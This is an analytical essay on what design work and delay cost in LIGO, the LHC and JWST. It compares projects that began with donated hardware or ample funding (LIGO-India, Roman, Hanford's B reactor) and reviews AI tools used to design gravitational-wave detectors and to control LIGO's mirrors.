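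The LHC figures come from CERN, which gives no price year for its francs. CERN's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the accelerator at 4.7 billion francs, a figure that probably excludes some of the research and testing. The detectors belong to separate collaborations of institutes. CERN paid for 14% of the materials for ATLAS and 20% of those for CMS, according to Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost*. Lebrun's *Building large particle accelerators with industry* (2017) notes that countries outside CERN contributed about 15% of the project's value, mostly as equipment.

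LEP's budget had already paid for the LHC's tunnel, including some width that LEP didn't need. According to Maiani and Bonolis, most northern member states, the UK in particular, wanted a narrow tunnel so that the cost would not endanger LEP's approval, while others wanted room for a later proton collider. They compromised on a tunnel wide enough for one superconducting ring but not two, which is why the LHC uses two-in-one magnets.

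### Where the money went

CERN's staff accounted for 1,224 million francs of the accelerator's cost, and materials for the other 3,756 million. Lebrun puts the cost of the main ring at about €2,200 million, of which magnets took 54%, civil engineering 15% and the cooling system 12%. At CERN's exchange rate, his total is about 3,400 million francs, so he probably left out CERN's staff. Civil engineering was expensive even with a free tunnel because the detectors needed new shafts and caverns.

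LIGO's 1996 budget lists most of the cost of the initial observatory:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Buildings and site work | 49.1 |
| Vacuum tubes | 48.7 |
| Other vacuum equipment | 42.2 |
| Covers for the tubes | 19.7 |
| Interferometers | 34.1 |
| Control and data systems | 12.3 |
| Monitoring and support equipment | 4.5 |
| Research and development | 23.5 |
| Rest of the approved $297 million, probably management and contingency | 63 |

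Between 1995 and 1996 the cost of the tubes rose by $4.9 million, mostly because of contract negotiations and extra work, according to LIGO. Managers covered most of the increase from the contingency budget and returned $2.9 million to it by trimming the vacuum equipment.

LIGO's initial detectors had a budget of $51 million. Advanced LIGO cost four times as much, before adjusting for inflation, and almost all of that money went to detectors.

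JWST's preliminary phases, which NASA calls formulation, cost over $1.5 billion. In 2018, NASA estimated that everything before operation would cost $8.8 billion, which leaves up to $7.3 billion for final design, construction and testing. Operation added another $0.9 billion.

The other two instruments are also expensive to run. The NSF budgeted $39 million a year for LIGO, so about five years of operation cost as much as the Advanced LIGO upgrade. CERN allocated about 1.1 billion francs a year to the LHC between 2009 and 2012. At that rate, four and a half years of operation cost as much as building the accelerator.

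### How much paid for design

None of these budgets lists design thinking as a separate item, so the shares below are guesses based on the closest items.

For the LHC, the cost item closest to design is CERN's staff, at 25% of the accelerator's cost. But many of those people were testing magnets, inspecting factories or supervising installation. The cold tests of the magnets alone took 640 person-years, according to Lebrun. If between a fifth and a half of the staff cost paid for design, then design was 5–12% of the accelerator's cost. Suppliers' engineers also did some design, which CERN paid for in the price of the parts, so 5–15% is a reasonable range.

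Research and development took 8% of LIGO's approved budget, and some of that money went to hardware. Other budget headings also covered design work on the buildings, tubes and interferometers, so design may have taken 10–20% of the total.

JWST's formulation phase accounted for about 16% of the final cost. That money paid for test mirrors and other new hardware as well as drawings and calculations, and engineers kept revising their models long after the phase ended. If half of the formulation money and 5–20% of the later development money paid for design thinking, then design thinking accounted for 12–23% of the final cost.

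### Why a month of delay is expensive

During a delay, a large project has to keep paying the people who know its hardware, because it will need them afterwards. By 2021 all of JWST's major parts had reached Northrop Grumman, and GAO found that the firm's workforce was the main remaining cost until the telescope shipped. Most of the remaining tasks had to be done in sequence, so the team stayed at nearly full size until the end.

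The 2018 review board used this to estimate the cost of its recommended delay. According to the report that NASA published, the project had spent an average of $34.7 million a month over the previous seven months. Moving the launch from October 2018 to March 2021 added 29 months:

29 × $34.7 million = $1,006 million, or about $1 billion.

NASA raised the total by only $828 million, perhaps because the existing budget already held some money for the period after October 2018.

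At that rate each day cost about $1.1 million. The loose fasteners delayed the project by about six months and so cost over $200 million, although the nuts cost almost nothing. NASA's 2010 panel had expected a year's delay to cost about $300 million, or $25 million a month. The rate in 2018 was nearly 40% higher, partly because of inflation.

Delay affected CERN's finances differently because CERN is a permanent laboratory and would have paid most of its staff whether or not the LHC was running. After the 2001 cost crisis, a later start even made its bills easier to pay. The main harm to CERN from delay was lost research.

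### How JWST's estimate doubled

| Date | Total ($ billion) | Planned launch | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | Nearly 5.0 | June 2014 | Baseline |
| April 2010 | 5.1 | June 2014 | Small additions for problems missing from the baseline |
| October 2010 | 6.5 | September 2015 | Known problems, postponed work, proper reserves and 15 more months |
| September 2011 | 8.8 | October 2018 | Three more years and a new plan |
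| June 2018 | 9.7 | March 2021 | Mistakes, sunshield problems and 29 more months |
| July 2020 | 9.7 | October 2021 | No increase, because reserves covered the delay |

The October 2010 figure was the review panel's own judgement. Goddard Space Flight Center gave the panel an estimate of $6.0 billion. The panel took the project's latest budget, added postponed work, known problems and reserves, and got $6.2 billion. A comparison with 20 earlier science missions suggested $6.5–6.8 billion. The panel noticed that Northrop Grumman had consistently completed only about 80 cents' worth of planned work for each dollar it spent, and allowing for that raised the top of the range to $7.3 billion.

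The panel found that the cost of NASA's part of the work had grown by about 55% and Northrop Grumman's by about 45%, although many people at NASA blamed the contractor.

The largest increase in JWST's cost came in 2011, when NASA drew up a new plan. At the panel's rate of $300 million a year, moving the launch from September 2015 to October 2018 would account for about $0.9 billion of the $2.3 billion increase. The rest presumably reflects a more complete estimate and larger reserves, both of which the panel had asked for. The panel had also warned that limiting each year's spending would delay the launch to 2017 or 2018 and cost more in the end. Congress capped the cost before operation at $8 billion, and the 2018 estimate exceeded that.

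The seven-month delay to the James Webb Space Telescope announced in 2020 would have cost about $240 million at the 2018 rate. NASA didn't have to raise the total, because it had reserves and Northrop Grumman had spent less than expected. The firm's spending was lower because it had lost part of its performance fee and its staff travelled less during the pandemic.

GAO calculated that by 2021 JWST's cost had grown by 95% since the 2009 baseline and its launch had slipped by 88 months. At $25–35 million a month, the delay cost $2.2–3.1 billion, or roughly half to two-thirds of the $4.7 billion increase, so NASA must also have spent more each month than the baseline allowed. For example, the baseline gave JWST $260 million for 2013, while the 2010 panel thought it needed $530 million.

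That limits what a designer could have saved. Some of the growth came from mistakes, but some paid for work that JWST had always needed and the baseline had left out. A more accurate estimate would have raised the first figure without making the telescope cheaper.

### What a better designer could save

A better designer could also have made the instruments themselves cheaper, as engineers did several times. When they planned the LEP tunnel, vertical shafts were very expensive. CERN's *LHC the guide* (2017) explains that the tunnel had to connect to an older accelerator, which left its tilt as the only thing they could adjust. They chose a slope of 1.4%, which kept the shafts as shallow as possible.

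CERN also saved money on the connections that carry current from room temperature to the cold magnets. Ordinary metal would have let in a lot of heat, so CERN made about 1,200 of the connections partly from a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than niobium-titanium. Lebrun calculates that this saved 5,000 litres of liquid helium an hour and 3.2 MW of electrical power, and avoided the need to buy another refrigeration plant.

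Using less material can help too. Air presses on LIGO's empty tubes from all sides, and a long, plain steel tube buckles at a pressure of about

p = 2E(t/D)³ / (1 − ν²),

where E is the stiffness of steel (about 200 billion pascals), t the wall thickness, D the tube's width and ν about 0.3 for steel. At atmospheric pressure, a tube 1.2 m wide needs walls more than 7 mm thick, before any safety margin. LIGO made the walls 3 mm thick and fitted stiffening strips about every metre, which saved roughly half the steel. But the strips cost money as well. Researchers at Hanford are looking for a better tube for Cosmic Explorer, a proposed detector ten times as large, because its stiffening rings would be a large extra expense, according to Tri-Cities Business News.

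Each such improvement reduces only one part of the cost. A designer who halved the cost of the LHC's cooling system would have cut the cost of the main ring by 6%. Halving the length of LIGO's arms would have saved up to $34 million on tubes and covers, 12% of the approved total, but also halved the signal.

JWST is the project where saving time would have saved the most money. Better design and procedures might have shortened its assembly and testing by six months to two years. At $34.7 million a month, that would have saved $0.2–0.8 billion.

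| | Initial LIGO | LHC accelerator | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on design (a guess) | 10–20% | 5–15% | 12–23% |
| Saving if design were free | $30–60 million | 250–750 million francs | $1.1–2.2 billion |
| Saving from a shorter schedule | About $12 million a year | Little | $0.2–0.8 billion |
| Main costs that would stay | Tubes, buildings and vacuum equipment | Magnets, caverns and cooling | Construction, tests and the people who did them |

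The last row accounts for most of each budget. Even with a perfect design, CERN would still have had to buy thousands of kilometres of superconducting cable and pay people to wind it into coils. NASA would still have had to pay for years of polishing mirrors and folding the sunshield, and for operating the telescope after launch.

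## Projects that began with a finished design or with ample money

When the US Army built a nuclear reactor at Hanford during the Second World War, it had money and legal powers that few science projects have had since, but its engineers were still changing the design as the work went on. LIGO-India and NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope instead received hardware that others had already designed and made, and their backers then had to find money and permission for the rest.

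### A detector in storage

The Advanced LIGO project made parts for three detectors, two for Hanford and one for Livingston. The LIGO Laboratory then decided that the second Hanford detector would be more useful far from the United States, because widely spaced detectors locate a source on the sky more precisely. It first offered the parts and the design to Australia, which would have had to pay for the buildings and the vacuum system. The Australian government did not commit the money by the October 2011 deadline, and Indian physicists proposed to take the detector the same year.

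The offer covered the cheaper part of an observatory. Advanced LIGO cost $205 million, so one of its three sets of parts is worth very roughly $70 million. India is spending 26 billion rupees, or about $300 million, according to Hindustan Times' *LIGO-India could be ready before 2030 deadline, says project scientist*. The Indian Express's *Nearly a year after tender, Rs 1,600-crore gravitational wave observatory in limbo* (2026) puts the cost at 23 billion rupees.

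| Period | What the project was doing | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to February 2016 | Waiting for the Indian cabinet's approval in principle | 4 to 5 |
| February 2016 to April 2023 | Choosing a site, buying land, getting clearances and a budget | 7 |
| April 2023 to April 2025 | Preparing to ask for bids | 2 |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | Choosing a contractor | 0.8 |
| February 2026 to 2030 | Construction, as planned | 4 |

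India's cabinet approved the LIGO-India detector in principle six days after LIGO announced its first detection. Early plans had the detector running by about 2024, but the government did not release the construction money until 2023. Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist, told Hindustan Times that the site had to be quiet, with available land, good access and support from the state government. The chosen site is at Aundha, in the Hingoli district of Maharashtra.

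When the Department of Atomic Energy asked for bids in April 2025, one of its officials expected construction to start later that year. The department extended the deadline several times and opened the financial bids in January 2026. On 10 February it told The Indian Express that only a site office stood at Aundha. The engineering firm Larsen & Toubro won the contract later that month. It has 48 months to construct the buildings, make and install 8 km of vacuum tube and supply the vacuum equipment, according to Indian Defense News' *L&T Secures Significant ₹2,500 Crore Contract To Build LIGO-India's Precision Infrastructure* (2026). The headline's 25 billion rupees is far more than the tender's 16 billion. In its press releases, the firm calls any order between 10 and 25 billion rupees "significant", so the headline probably gives the top of that range, not the contract price.

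In September 2026 the contractor was levelling the ground, and Sanjit Mitra, the project's spokesman, still expected LIGO-India to be finished by 2030 (Sakal, *LIGO India Hingoli*, 2026). Adhikari thinks it could be finished earlier. Officials are still working out how to keep the site quiet. *Atomic Energy Director Reviews LIGO India Project In Hingoli* (Gajbhiye, 2026) describes a meeting about restrictions on quarrying, blasting, heavy machinery, railways and windmills up to 60 km away.

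Even with a familiar detector and a finish by 2030, the first observations seem more likely to come later, in the early 2030s, at least 20 years after the proposal. At Hanford, the first lock came 17 months after the last bake-out of the vacuum tubes, and tuning took years more.

The four years planned for construction are close to the 4.8 years the Americans needed at Hanford, without a finished detector, from the start of construction to the last bake-out. The free design did not shorten this stage, because tubes and buildings have to be made again at each site. It also did little to shorten the 14 or 15 years before construction, most of which went on approvals, land and contracts. A superhuman designer could perhaps have shortened the two years before the tender, if engineers spent them on drawings and specifications.

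Meanwhile, LIGO-India's design has aged. The parts date from before 2015, and the project's scientists now plan to add quantum squeezing, which reduces noise caused by the quantum nature of laser light.

India's delay may have other causes, though. Nobody there had built such an observatory before, and the pandemic came midway through the seven-year wait for money. Another detector is also less urgent than the first, since gravitational-wave astronomy can continue without it. India's physicists might have waited just as long for a project that needed no foreign hardware.

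### A telescope from the spy agency

In 2010 a committee of American astronomers ranked a wide-field infrared telescope first among large space missions. Stahl's *How History can inform an Analysis of Alternatives Study* gives the recommended mirror size as 1.5 m across. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds America's spy satellites, gave NASA two unused telescopes with 2.4 m mirrors, the same size as Hubble's. NASA built the infrared telescope, now called Roman, around one of them.

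According to Stahl's figures, Hubble's makers produced its 4.5 m² main mirror at about 1 m² a year and about $12 million per square metre in 2010 dollars. At those rates, a new mirror of the same size for Roman would have taken roughly four and a half years and cost roughly $54 million, a little over 1% of the mission's cost. NASA could have made the mirror while it worked on other parts, so the gift saved between zero and four and a half years.

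The contractor, now called L3Harris, still had to reshape the donated mirror for its new job, recoat it and build the rest of the telescope assembly. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the company's contract had grown from $196 million to $377 million by February 2024. NASA's changes to the requirements added $129 million, and overruns added $52 million.

The telescope was also late. After a 2021 replan, L3Harris was due to deliver it in August 2023, but by March 2024 the date had slipped to September 2024. The auditors blamed several kinds of trouble:

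- The firm could not hire enough staff, and the new people needed more training and supervision than planned.
- Engineers had not reviewed the design of a large test mirror well enough before manufacture and had to change it.
- Drawings showed that one piece of test equipment would overheat in the vacuum chamber.
- A faulty part from a supplier forced L3Harris to rebuild and retest electrical boards, which took about eight months and cost about half a million dollars.

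A superhuman designer would probably have caught the two design faults, but the staffing problem and the bad part would have remained. NASA complained in 2023 that L3Harris was affecting the mission's critical path by neglecting the most urgent work. The telescope could therefore delay the mission even though its main mirror had existed for years.

Roman also needed much more than a telescope. Its main camera has 18 detectors of 16 million pixels each, and a second instrument, the coronagraph, blocks a star's light so that astronomers can photograph its planets. Russell (2021) told Congress in *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* that Roman had proved only four of its nine critical technologies by its preliminary design review. JWST had proved all of its critical technologies by that stage.

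### Roman against its baseline

NASA started formal work on Roman in February 2016, four years after the gift. JWST was taking a large share of the astrophysics budget, which probably explains much of the wait. An independent review in 2017 concluded that NASA could not build the mission with the money it had. NASA saved $50 million by dropping part of the main camera, and it made the coronagraph a technology demonstration that could fail without delaying the launch. It also separated the work of two of its centres that had been in conflict over priorities. By 2021 the White House had proposed cancelling Roman three years running, and Popular Science reported another "close brush with cancellation in 2025".

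| | Baseline, February 2020 | Replan, June 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | $3,591 million | $3,909 million | Not final |
| Coronagraph | $343 million | $407 million | Not final |
| Total, including operation | $3,934 million | $4,316 million | Within the replan, as of early 2026 |
| Launch | October 2026 | May 2027 | 30 August 2026 |

Russell attributed all of the 2021 increase, $382 million and seven months, to the pandemic. NASA described the launch as "ahead of schedule and on budget". Roman launched about two months before its original date, so it was ahead of schedule under both the original and revised plans. It was on budget only under the revised plan, whose budget was 10% above the baseline. Project managers gave GAO a lower cost estimate in January 2026, but NASA had not finalized it.

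Engineers found faults here too when they tested the telescope, instruments and spacecraft in a cold vacuum in August 2025. One of the camera's 18 detectors could not send data, so they reprogrammed its electronics to bypass the problem, and the fix worked on the flight hardware. Frost was also forming on the detectors, so they planned to dry out the observatory after launch and warm the detectors from time to time.

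By mid-October 2026 the team had focused the main camera. Its optics had an error of 63 nm, against a requirement of about 90 nm, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA says Roman's main camera beats its predictions*. On 22 October NASA (2026) announced the start of science commissioning, the last phase before observations. As of 4 December the agency planned to release the first images on 7 December. The science programme should begin on 1 January 2027, according to a Russian news report, *NASA покажет первые снимки телескопа «Нэнси Грейс Роман» 7 декабря* (2026).

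Roman took 10.5 years from the start of formal work to launch, and JWST took nearly 23. The free telescope probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Unlike JWST, Roman has a single rigid mirror and no folding sunshield. It weighs about 10 tonnes, compared with 6 for JWST, so its designers could use sturdier parts. Engineers could cool Roman's telescope, instruments and spacecraft together in one chamber, which was not possible with JWST. When Roman's reserves ran low, NASA added money, including $66 million in 2024, whereas JWST's managers had postponed work.

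### Hanford's B reactor

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium that never produced more than about 200 watts. The Army wanted reactors of 250 million watts to make plutonium for atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, gave the work to the chemical company DuPont. Workers broke ground at Hanford in June 1943 and began loading uranium into the first reactor, called B, 15 months later, in September 1944.

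The design was far from finished when DuPont started. The company first meant to cool the reactor with helium and changed to river water in February 1943. A pilot reactor in Tennessee did not start until that November, and it was cooled by air, so it could not test water cooling. Engineers also struggled to seal the uranium in watertight aluminium cans and had no reliable method until the summer of 1944, when the building was nearly ready.

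Within hours of reaching a useful power in late September 1944, the reactor lost power and shut down. It recovered the next day, then lost power again. Physicists traced the problem to xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium splits and absorbs so many neutrons that it can stop the chain reaction. They had calculated that 1,500 channels of fuel would be enough, but DuPont's engineers had insisted on 2,004 as a margin against unknown problems. Operators loaded the spare channels, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945.

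A superhuman designer would have known that some fission product might absorb neutrons, and at least one of the physicists had worried about this. But nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs them. DuPont had the money to build extra channels as a safeguard against missing data.

The Army got this speed partly by skipping steps that slow a civilian project:

- Competition: Groves chose DuPont without asking for bids, and the contract paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar.
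- Approval: Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for.
- Land: Groves approved the site in January 1943, within weeks of an officer's first visit. The government soon evicted about 1,500 residents, many with only weeks to leave, and cut off the Wanapum people from their fishing grounds.
- Review: No independent regulator checked the design, and builders started before the drawings were complete.
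- Safety: The reactor returned its cooling water to the Columbia River. The plants that extracted the plutonium released hundreds of thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air in their first few years.

DuPont took precautions, such as a remote site and several independent ways to shut down the reactor. But the people living downwind had no say, and the government did not tell them about the iodine for four decades.

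Money mattered as much as permission. Hanford employed about 45,000 construction workers at its peak, and its three reactors and plutonium plants had cost about $390 million by the end of 1945, perhaps $7 billion in today's money. No yearly cap forced managers to postpone work, and the Army's priority rating put the project's orders for steel and equipment ahead of other customers'.

### Why a reactor is a poor stand-in for a telescope

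Machinists at Hanford cut the reactor's graphite blocks to within about a tenth of a millimetre, while JWST's mirrors had to be accurate to 20 nm, about 5,000 times finer. The reactor's builders could also allow for what they didn't know by adding fuel channels, but an extra mirror segment does not make the other 18 smoother, and a second laser does not steady a shaking mirror. Operators could also change the reactor after switching it on, whereas nobody could repair JWST in space.

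The gaseous diffusion plant in Tennessee, another part of the bomb project, is a better guide to what happens when a necessary material doesn't exist yet. The plant separated two kinds of uranium by pushing a corrosive gas through a metal barrier with microscopic holes. It had the same money and powers as Hanford. Its managers began building in 1943 without a working barrier, switched to a different type of barrier in January 1944, and did not start the first part of the plant until early 1945. Money allowed them to build the plant and develop the barrier at the same time, but they still could not start the plant until the barrier was ready. The LHC's cable makers were in a similar position with far less money.

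The choice of start date matters here as well. The B Reactor reached full power a little over two years after the Chicago chain reaction, but five and a half years after July 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed arranging uranium in a block of graphite. The early work had only very small grants.

| | LIGO-India | Roman | B reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received at the start | Detector design and one set of parts | A 2.4 m telescope | Money, priority and legal powers |
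| Still missing | Money, land, buildings, vacuum system | Money, instruments, spacecraft | Much of the design, a way to seal the fuel |
| Before construction or final approval | 14 to 15 years | About 9.5 years | 0.5 years (4 from Szilard's proposal) |
| From then to working instrument | 4 years planned, plus installation and tuning | About 7 years | 1.7 years |

The table splits Roman's timeline at February 2020, when NASA committed to the baseline, although contractors were already making parts by then. The table suggests that projects can still take 15 to 20 years when much of the design already exists, and that a large and partly unproven machine can take two to six years once it has money and permission. Three cases are too few to establish either range. People remember the bomb project because it worked, and the last column would look less impressive if the table included wartime programmes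 that spent freely and failed.

LIGO-India and Roman are also imperfect tests of what a superhuman designer could do. They received finished hardware, which a designer alone could not have supplied, but only part of the design. A superhuman designer would also have planned India's buildings and tubes, Roman's camera and test equipment, and every work procedure, and could have revised all these plans whenever the budget changed.

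## What AI design tools have done for scientific instruments

Software has found layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that beat a leading human design in simulation, but nobody has built any of them. A neural network has also steadied LIGO's real mirrors with far less noise than the usual controller, in tests that lasted well over an hour in total. These tools help with design and with tuning after an instrument is switched on, but they leave the stages in between largely unchanged.

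### Turning a layout into numbers

An optimiser is a program that keeps adjusting a set of numbers to improve a score. It works well for quantities that can take any value within a range, such as a laser's power or a mirror's reflectivity, but badly for the layout of an interferometer, because a mirror is either there or not. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) estimated in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, far too many to optimise one by one.

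They avoided this problem by starting from a grid that contains a huge number of layouts. Each cell of the grid holds a beam splitter with four mirrors around it. Laser light or squeezed light enters the grid from three sides, and a detector collects the output on the fourth. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the optimiser can remove a mirror by gradually raising its transmission. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including distances and mirror masses. With the right settings, it reproduces Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO.

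For each design, a simulator called Finesse calculated the noise at 100 frequencies. When the team used fewer, the optimiser produced useless designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the scored frequencies.

The team also set limits similar to Voyager's. No light path could be longer than 4 km, and mirrors had to weigh between 10 g and 200 kg. Every element had to lose at least 5 parts per million of the light. A mirror could reflect no more than 3.5 MW and let through no more than 2 kW.

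The team's program, Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel, each improving one design step by step. Better designs went into a shared pool, and new searches usually started from the best of them. Another routine removed parts that made no difference. This took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or two months on 1,000 processors.

### Gains in simulation

The team optimised more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each target before comparing it with the new layouts, which might otherwise have won only because Voyager had not been tuned for the job. The table gives the factor by which the best new design improved sensitivity at the frequency where it gained most.

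| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Neutron stars just after they merge | 800–3,000 | 9.0 | 5.3 |

At 10–30 Hz, more of the gain seems to come from retuning the human layout than from changing it. Average gains are also smaller than the peak gains. The supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive on average, which would give about 3.8 times as many detections. The design for neutron stars after a merger was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which would give about 69 times as many.

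More than 50 designs beat the retuned Voyager, and Krenn and colleagues explained three of them in detail. One replaces Voyager's single 152 W laser in the middle with two 36 W lasers that feed the arms from their far ends. It then passes the outgoing light through a 3 km cavity, which cancels much of the noise from light pressure. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari's team needed months to understand how this worked, and recognised a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

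The supernova design sends its outgoing light through a 17 m cavity between two 10 g mirrors, which move easily when light pushes on them. In the simulation, this made the signal about 1,000 times stronger and the noise only slightly stronger.

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had had the AI's insights. That is much less than the factors in the table, which compare different detectors and leave out some kinds of noise. A 10–15% gain is useful because it would let LIGO search 33–52% more space. But Advanced LIGO's first run reached about 40 times as much space as the initial detectors' last run, so the gain would probably not have been enough for the initial detectors to make a discovery.

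### What stands between the designs and a detector

The gains in the table don't account for noise from heat in the mirror coatings. When the team included it, the designs with short cavities were unacceptably noisy. A longer cavity spreads the beam over more of the mirror, which averages out some of this noise, so the team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised the designs again. Even then, the design with the 3 km cavity needs better coatings to reach its full sensitivity at low frequencies.

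The two lasers would also have to stay in step more precisely than current technology may allow, though engineers could split one laser instead. Mirrors weighing 10 g are hard to keep cool in intense light. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's research group, adds that some beam splitters would need reflectivity accurate to within about 0.1%. The group had not yet included noise from the mirrors' suspensions or from the controls that keep them aligned.

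Urania could shorten design work but make prototyping take longer. Signal recycling needed only one extra mirror, yet it took 22 years to get from a proposal to an installed detector. Much of that time was spent waiting for other things, but Urania's layouts add several unproven parts at once. However, the team thinks most of the layouts would fit LIGO's existing sites without new kilometre-long tubes, which would avoid some of the slowest construction.

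Researchers have built at least one much smaller experiment designed by software. A related program, searching for a way to link the quantum states of two photons that had never interacted, found a simpler arrangement than the standard one. Mario Krenn, whose group wrote the program, was convinced the design was wrong. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it, and it worked.

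### Faster simulators

Urania used most of its computing time to run the simulator, Finesse. To find out which way to change a design, the optimiser has to nudge each adjustable number separately and run Finesse again. A grid with 169 of these numbers needs 170 runs of about 1.2 seconds each, so a single step takes more than three minutes.

*Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the simulator Finesse. The surrogate can calculate the effects of changing each number in a design all at once, and on a graphics processor it took less than 0.3 seconds to run one improvement step on 20,000 designs.

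They first trained the surrogate on a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which stayed within the limits on light power. They then used it to produce better designs, checked these with Finesse and added the results to the training data. They repeated this for five rounds. The table shows how long each method took to reach a noise level of 10⁻²², averaged over a wide range of frequencies. The surrogate's times include training and checking.

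| Adjustable numbers | Finesse alone | Surrogate, checked with Finesse |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 5.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 85 | 90 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 169 | Not reached in 5 days | 7.4 hours |

The comparison somewhat overstates the surrogate's advantage, because the surrogate used graphics processors as well as the 256 processor cores that Finesse had. On the smallest grid, Finesse alone eventually found a design about five times less noisy than the surrogate's. The grids in this test contained only lasers, mirrors, beam splitters and a detector in fixed positions. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that matching the best detectors would require more components and layouts.

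As an alternative to a surrogate, Krenn and a colleague (2025) described a new simulator, closely modelled on Finesse, that calculates the effect of every change directly and so needs no training.

Saving days of computing shortens a project only if other work is waiting for the results. LIGO spent at most two years working only on paper, and much of that time went to deciding what to calculate. A surrogate looks like it would have helped JWST more, since each cycle of its combined models took three to six months, but it would have had to learn from far fewer examples than the surrogate for the detectors did. That one was trained on millions of Finesse runs, which was possible only because each run took about a second. JWST's engineers could not have run their combined models a million times.

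Accelerator and particle-detector designers use similar methods. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Auralee Edelen and colleagues on speeding up accelerator optimisation by orders of magnitude, and a 2025 paper by Kylian Schmidt and colleagues on designing calorimeters, which measure particles' energy. Tools like these might have led CERN to its wider magnet coils before 1993, because the case for those coils rested on calculation. They would have helped much less with the magnets' quenches, which CERN could study only by building coils.

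### Choosing where to put a detector

Physicists usually choose a detector's design first and then study how it would fit particular sites. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) tried to optimise the site and part of the design together for two hypothetical L-shaped detectors in the Spanish countryside.

The program IfoScout first places the detectors on a map by trial and error. At each step it can move the corner of an L, or the end of one arm, in any of four directions. Longer arms raise its score. Arms that cross roads or need tunnels and bridges lower it, and arms that run through a village or a nature reserve lower it much more. A second stage then adjusts the curvature of the mirrors to get the best range.

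| | Arms at the two sites (km) | Tunnels (km) | Range at the two sites (Mpc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious network | 12 and 7.5 | 10.6 | 696 and 449 |
| Ambitious network | 22 and 9.5 | 34.8 | 1,160 and 564 |
| Advanced LIGO's design, for comparison | 4 | None | 195 |

Most of the gain comes from longer arms. The largest detector has arms 5.5 times as long as LIGO's and a range 5.9 times as great. The team had to correct the results by hand, moving the detectors by up to 500 m to avoid houses or cross a road at a better place.

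IfoScout assumed a flat Earth. A straight 22 km tube with both ends at ground level would run about 9.5 m below the surface in the middle, because the ground curves. The program counted a stretch as a tunnel only when it lay more than 5 m underground, so a real detector on those sites would probably need more digging than the program calculated.

Nobody measured how much time IfoScout saved. It could shorten early surveys, but it could not have got LIGO-India its land, clearances or budget any sooner. The ambitious network might take longer to build because, although it needs no new technology, it needs 63 km of vacuum tube, about four times as much as LIGO's two sites.

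### A learned controller on LIGO's mirrors

LIGO's mirrors have to hang at the right distance and point in exactly the right direction. Ocean waves and other sources of ground motion keep tilting them, so sensors measure the tilt and a controller pushes back. It has to push hard below about 3 Hz, where the disturbance is strongest. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the sensors' noise is far larger than any real tilt they could measure, so a controller that responds to that noise shakes the mirror needlessly.

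Engineers use filters to weaken the response above 3 Hz. But a steeper filter delays the push, and a push that comes too late can make the mirror swing more. LIGO's engineers have been refining this compromise for over a decade.

*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes using a small neural network for the hardest of the alignment controls at LIGO's Livingston observatory. This control handles a kind of tilt that the pressure of the laser light makes unstable. The team came from Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy.

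The team measured how the mirrors responded and built a simulation from the measurements. The network then practised in the simulation, mostly in sessions of about 17 minutes, using reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error according to a score. The score had separate parts for the mirror's pointing error and for the strength of the control signal in the bands where it should be quiet. Each part was a number between 0 and 1, and the team multiplied them together. A controller that scored 0.95 on two parts and 0.05 on the third got only about 0.045 overall, so it could not make up for a noisy band by pointing well.

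The simulation also varied the ground motion and the strength of the instability, so the network would not depend on one exact version of the detector. The team tried the method on part of Caltech's 40 m prototype as well. In 2024, the trained network replaced the standard controller in LIGO's software at Livingston.

Google DeepMind's controllers reduced control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of that band. That put control noise well below the noise from light pressure, which had been the team's goal. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the controllers worked as well on the real detector as in simulation.

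The reduction applies to the noise from one of LIGO's many controls. Independent noises add as squares, so removing a source half as large as the total lowers the total by only 13%. To improve LIGO's sensitivity by much, the team would have to treat other controls the same way. The network's noise also varied somewhat over time, though the team still found a clear benefit for detecting signals.

The network's advantage over an older kind of optimisation was that LIGO could safely use it. The older method did about as well in simulation, but its controllers reacted very aggressively to disturbances and were unstable on their own, so the team judged them unfit for a working observatory.

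Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO* says designing one of these controls by hand takes weeks to months, while training the network takes hours. Developing the method took much longer. LIGO (2025) dates first contact with Google DeepMind to about four years before the results appeared, and calls the method a proof of concept that needs longer tests. Applying the method to another control should be faster, but engineers would have to measure the mirrors' response again. Those measurements interrupt observing, and pushing the mirrors too hard can knock the interferometer out of lock for 30 to 90 minutes.

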